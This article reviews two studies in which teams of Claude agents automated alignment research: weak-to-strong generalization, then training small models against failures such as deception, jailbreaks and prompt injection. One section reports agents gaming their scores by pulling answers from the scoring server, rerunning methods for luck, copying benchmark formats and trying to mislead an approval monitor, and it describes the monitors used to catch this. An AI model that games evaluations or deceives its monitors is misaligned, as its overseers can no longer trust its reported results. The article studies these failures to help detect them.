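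The other authors have no known connection to the group except through OpenAI. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on the April study, and Kirchner also worked on the August one. Both were Burns's co-authors on weak-to-strong generalization. Liang Qiu works on scalable oversight at Anthropic, according to Qiu's personal page. Joe Benton was the third author of the April study. Burns was not an author of either study.

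### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Their task was to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if a strong student model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a copy of itself trained on correct labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). Both are small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

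The agents worked on a dataset of chat replies, where a model has to predict which of two replies is better. Wen and colleagues moved the correct labels from the agents' workspaces to a separate server, which returned a PGR for each set of predictions. They used an in-distribution test, with comparisons from the same sources as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test, with comparisons from two other collections.

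As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

This comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked, while the researchers tuned existing methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. A method chosen for its score on particular data will usually do somewhat worse on new data, so 0.97 is probably an overestimate of how well the winning method works in general.

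Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In preliminary trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, because they ran full experiments without first trying the idea in a small test.

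Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 454 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that people's only meaningful role in this work was proposing research directions. That understates their part, since people also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided what would count as success.

### Combining CCS with evolutionary search

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, started with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues had developed at Berkeley. It has five steps:

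1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, and train a CCS probe on the activations of each layer. Keep the probe with the lowest loss. Of the two possible labellings, choose the one that agrees with the weak teacher more often.
2. Compare the probe's answer for each pair with the teacher's. If they agree, give the pair a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, take the lower confidence and multiply it by a small number, ε.
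3. Draw a new training set in which pairs with high weights appear more often, and train the strong model on the teacher's labels for one pass.
4. Improve the model by *evolution strategy*, a form of trial and error. Make a small random change to some of its weights, try the opposite change too, and move the weights towards whichever version scores better on a measure that needs no labels.
5. Repeat the procedure with 16 random starting points and combine the resulting models' predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15 percent on each side.

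If the probe is 90 percent confident, the teacher is 70 percent confident and ε is 0.1, a pair has a weight of 0.9 when they agree but only 0.07 when they disagree, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

The measure in step 4 resembles the CCS loss. Let p be the model's probability that the first reply is better, and q its probability that the first reply is better after the two have swapped places. A consistent model has p = 1 − q. The score for one pair is

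[1 − |p − (1 − q)|] · |2p − 1|,

where the first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence.

| Model | p | q | Consistency | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same reply in both orders | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score penalizes a preference for whichever reply comes first. But a model that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent and could get the full score. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same objection to CCS in 2023. Here the weak teacher's labels offer some protection against this, because they guide the model before the trial and error begins. The PGR of 0.93 measures the whole procedure, so it does not show how much CCS contributed.

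CCS was a published method, so no alumnus had to introduce it to these agents. A person may still have pointed an agent towards it, because one of the starting directions was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation.

Other successful methods were much simpler. One first trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, nearly three times the human baseline.

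### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' methods on datasets the agents had not used to develop them. The tasks were to judge whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the results. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less reliable for code.

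A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, was less successful. Performance rose by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on Sonnet 4.

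The method in the trial estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the replies, and then corrects the labels. On Anthropic's data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to support many useful corrections. The researchers had measured these preferences only by asking for a single letter, A or B, and suspected that a better measurement would help. They also concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, so a method may fail where those features are missing.

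### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, each failure had its own team of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8. Other agents first surveyed the literature. The team then proposed training methods one after another, tried each on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared the scores. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not train the model on their own answers or any larger model's, so a method could not succeed just by copying a better-behaved model.

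For each failure, the agents optimized their methods against three to five scores from public benchmarks or separate parts of them. Their instructions named these benchmarks but included no test questions. A hidden benchmark then tested whether the improvement carried over. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved on the visible benchmarks.

| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden benchmark contained | Gap closed (%) |
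|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices between reward and ethics in text-based games | 96 |
| Deception | Says what it represents as false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | Attacks on an agent that uses tools | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | A new family of disguises | 67 |
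| Social bias | Lets demographic groups influence what it writes | Scenes with two people, in new occupations | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Cases under European data protection law | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Unfamiliar text-based games | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources | 40 |
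| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | False premises and repeated pushback | 26 |

For each visible benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that training closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the 0.40 gap to a perfect score. PGR is calculated the same way, except that its ceiling is the score the model could achieve with correct labels.

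The overall score is the *geometric mean* of these shares. For k benchmarks, it is

[closed(1) × closed(2) × … × closed(k)]^(1/k).

A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third scores (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3), or about 20 percent, although its ordinary average is 60 percent. A method that closes half of the gap on all three scores 50 percent. If a method closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

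Results from teams given only one benchmark show the reason for this strict rule. One such team, working on prompt injection, closed 70.9 percent of the gap on its own benchmark. Its method closed only 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a third. Three larger teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark all improved their own scores, but the average change on tests they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

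Kang and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2019 with image classifiers trained against a single attack. Using several varied benchmarks appears to have reduced it, because the highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark for each failure to choose one of the leading methods for further tests, which makes the benchmarks less independent. The improvement persisted when they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the worst behaviour in each conversation. The trained models did better in almost every case.

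Improvement in Petri varied widely. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations, about 86 percent of the way to the best possible score of 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only about 28 percent of the way, even though the method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the visible benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in Petri as the winner. The Petri and benchmark scales are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that high benchmark scores can exaggerate how much a model's behaviour has improved.

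### The capability check

A model could become safer by becoming less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested each trained model on three capability benchmarks: 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method if the 95 percent confidence interval for any score was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

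This check detects only large losses. For accuracy p on n questions, the interval extends about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

on either side of the measured score. At 70 percent accuracy on 200 questions, that is 6.4 percentage points. The intervals of the two models stop overlapping only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points.

IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every one of these methods passed the capability check. Any one drop could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way. GSM8K also fell by 10 points with the method for reward hacking. Anthropic's summary says the agents improved the safety benchmarks without degrading capabilities. The full report, however, says the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not certify that they are unchanged.

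The tradeoff was clearer in a separate experiment, in which 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. This experiment added a check for *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6, while one that scored 48.0 failed because it made the model refuse too much. Small tradeoffs among the ten safety goals were also common. Of the 340 submissions that the researchers scored, 135 made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, but only two made it significantly worse on any of the ten goals. The main conflict was between the safety goals as a group and the model's willingness to help with harmless requests.

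### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The research team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

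The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. It closed 67 percent of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10 percent for the best human idea, and 26 percent on sycophancy, compared with 12 percent. People did best on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents' method scored 20 percent higher than the best human idea.

The comparison's main weakness is that people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. This was a severe handicap under the scoring rule, because a method that failed on one benchmark scored zero regardless of its other merits. Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias. An agent could see which benchmark its method had failed and try again.

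The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. That could explain much of the difference on sycophancy but not the difference on jailbreaks.

People and agents sometimes had very similar ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using the model's own answers as targets. This suggests that the agents' advantage came largely from testing and refining ideas, and less from having better ones. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

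To see whether human ideas could improve the agents' work, they also started 30 runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, though giving the agents different directions had helped a great deal in April. The April directions were vague, while the August proposals were detailed, and the August agents also had a literature survey. When five agents started from five different human ideas about jailbreaks, most of the extra diversity disappeared within about 20 methods.

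### Aligning a stronger Claude model

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one, which is closer to how a company might align a successor to its best model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models differed little in ability, scoring 156 and 158 respectively on an index of general capability.

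Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same Petri scores that the researchers used to compare the two models, while production training has to prevent many other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

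### How the agents gamed the scores

Agents in the April study found several ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the weak teacher and relied on the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or determined which model had written each solution and how reliable that model was. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

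Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction for only one test question and submit again. If the PGR rose, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but new tricks appeared as they patched the old ones. Limiting the number of submissions worked only if the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours. The out-of-distribution tests did not reliably help, because shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the test questions from other sources. The researchers therefore recommended testing methods on entirely new datasets.

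The August study closed off some of these routes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not change one answer at a time. The operating system blocked their access to the hidden data. Before each training run, one AI monitor checked the code for rule violations, and another checked that the code matched the agent's written description of the method. Afterwards, AI monitors searched the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones.

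The monitors confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck. In ten, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

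The true rate could be higher, because these are only the attempts the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 often revealed its intentions in its reasoning, which made it easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a future agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring.

### Problems without a clean score

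The most important objection to both studies is that they used problems with a clear numerical score, which the hardest alignment problems lack. An agent can improve a PGR only where someone has the correct labels, and nobody has them for work that people cannot judge.

The researchers accept much of this. In April, Anthropic wrote that the agents' success did not mean that frontier models were general-purpose alignment scientists, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. In August, Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for safety, because an agent's mistakes are more dangerous when flawed human judgement might miss them. They contrast their task with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which are much harder to score.

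Wen and colleagues' more ambitious reply is that if agents find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents to judge research that has no clean score. They add that people can already delegate well-defined problems to agents and spend more time on the rest.

The second part of this reply is convincing, because the agents cost little to run and found useful methods. The first part depends on whether the methods transfer, and the evidence for that is mixed. The best method did very well on mathematics but less well on code, and a different method did not clearly improve Sonnet 4. The researchers could see these differences only because they had the correct answers.

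People can also check a method by reading it. Wen and colleagues still understood the agents' methods and spent far less time verifying them than they would have spent inventing them. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

Rare and newly discovered failures are a more immediate problem, because they often have no benchmark for agents to optimize against. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, and turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. They also call for better estimates of very rare risks, citing Angell and colleagues. Even with a good test, progress may be slower than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where agents could try hundreds of ideas because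 each took half an hour to train. A failure that appears only after days of independent work would take days to observe even once.
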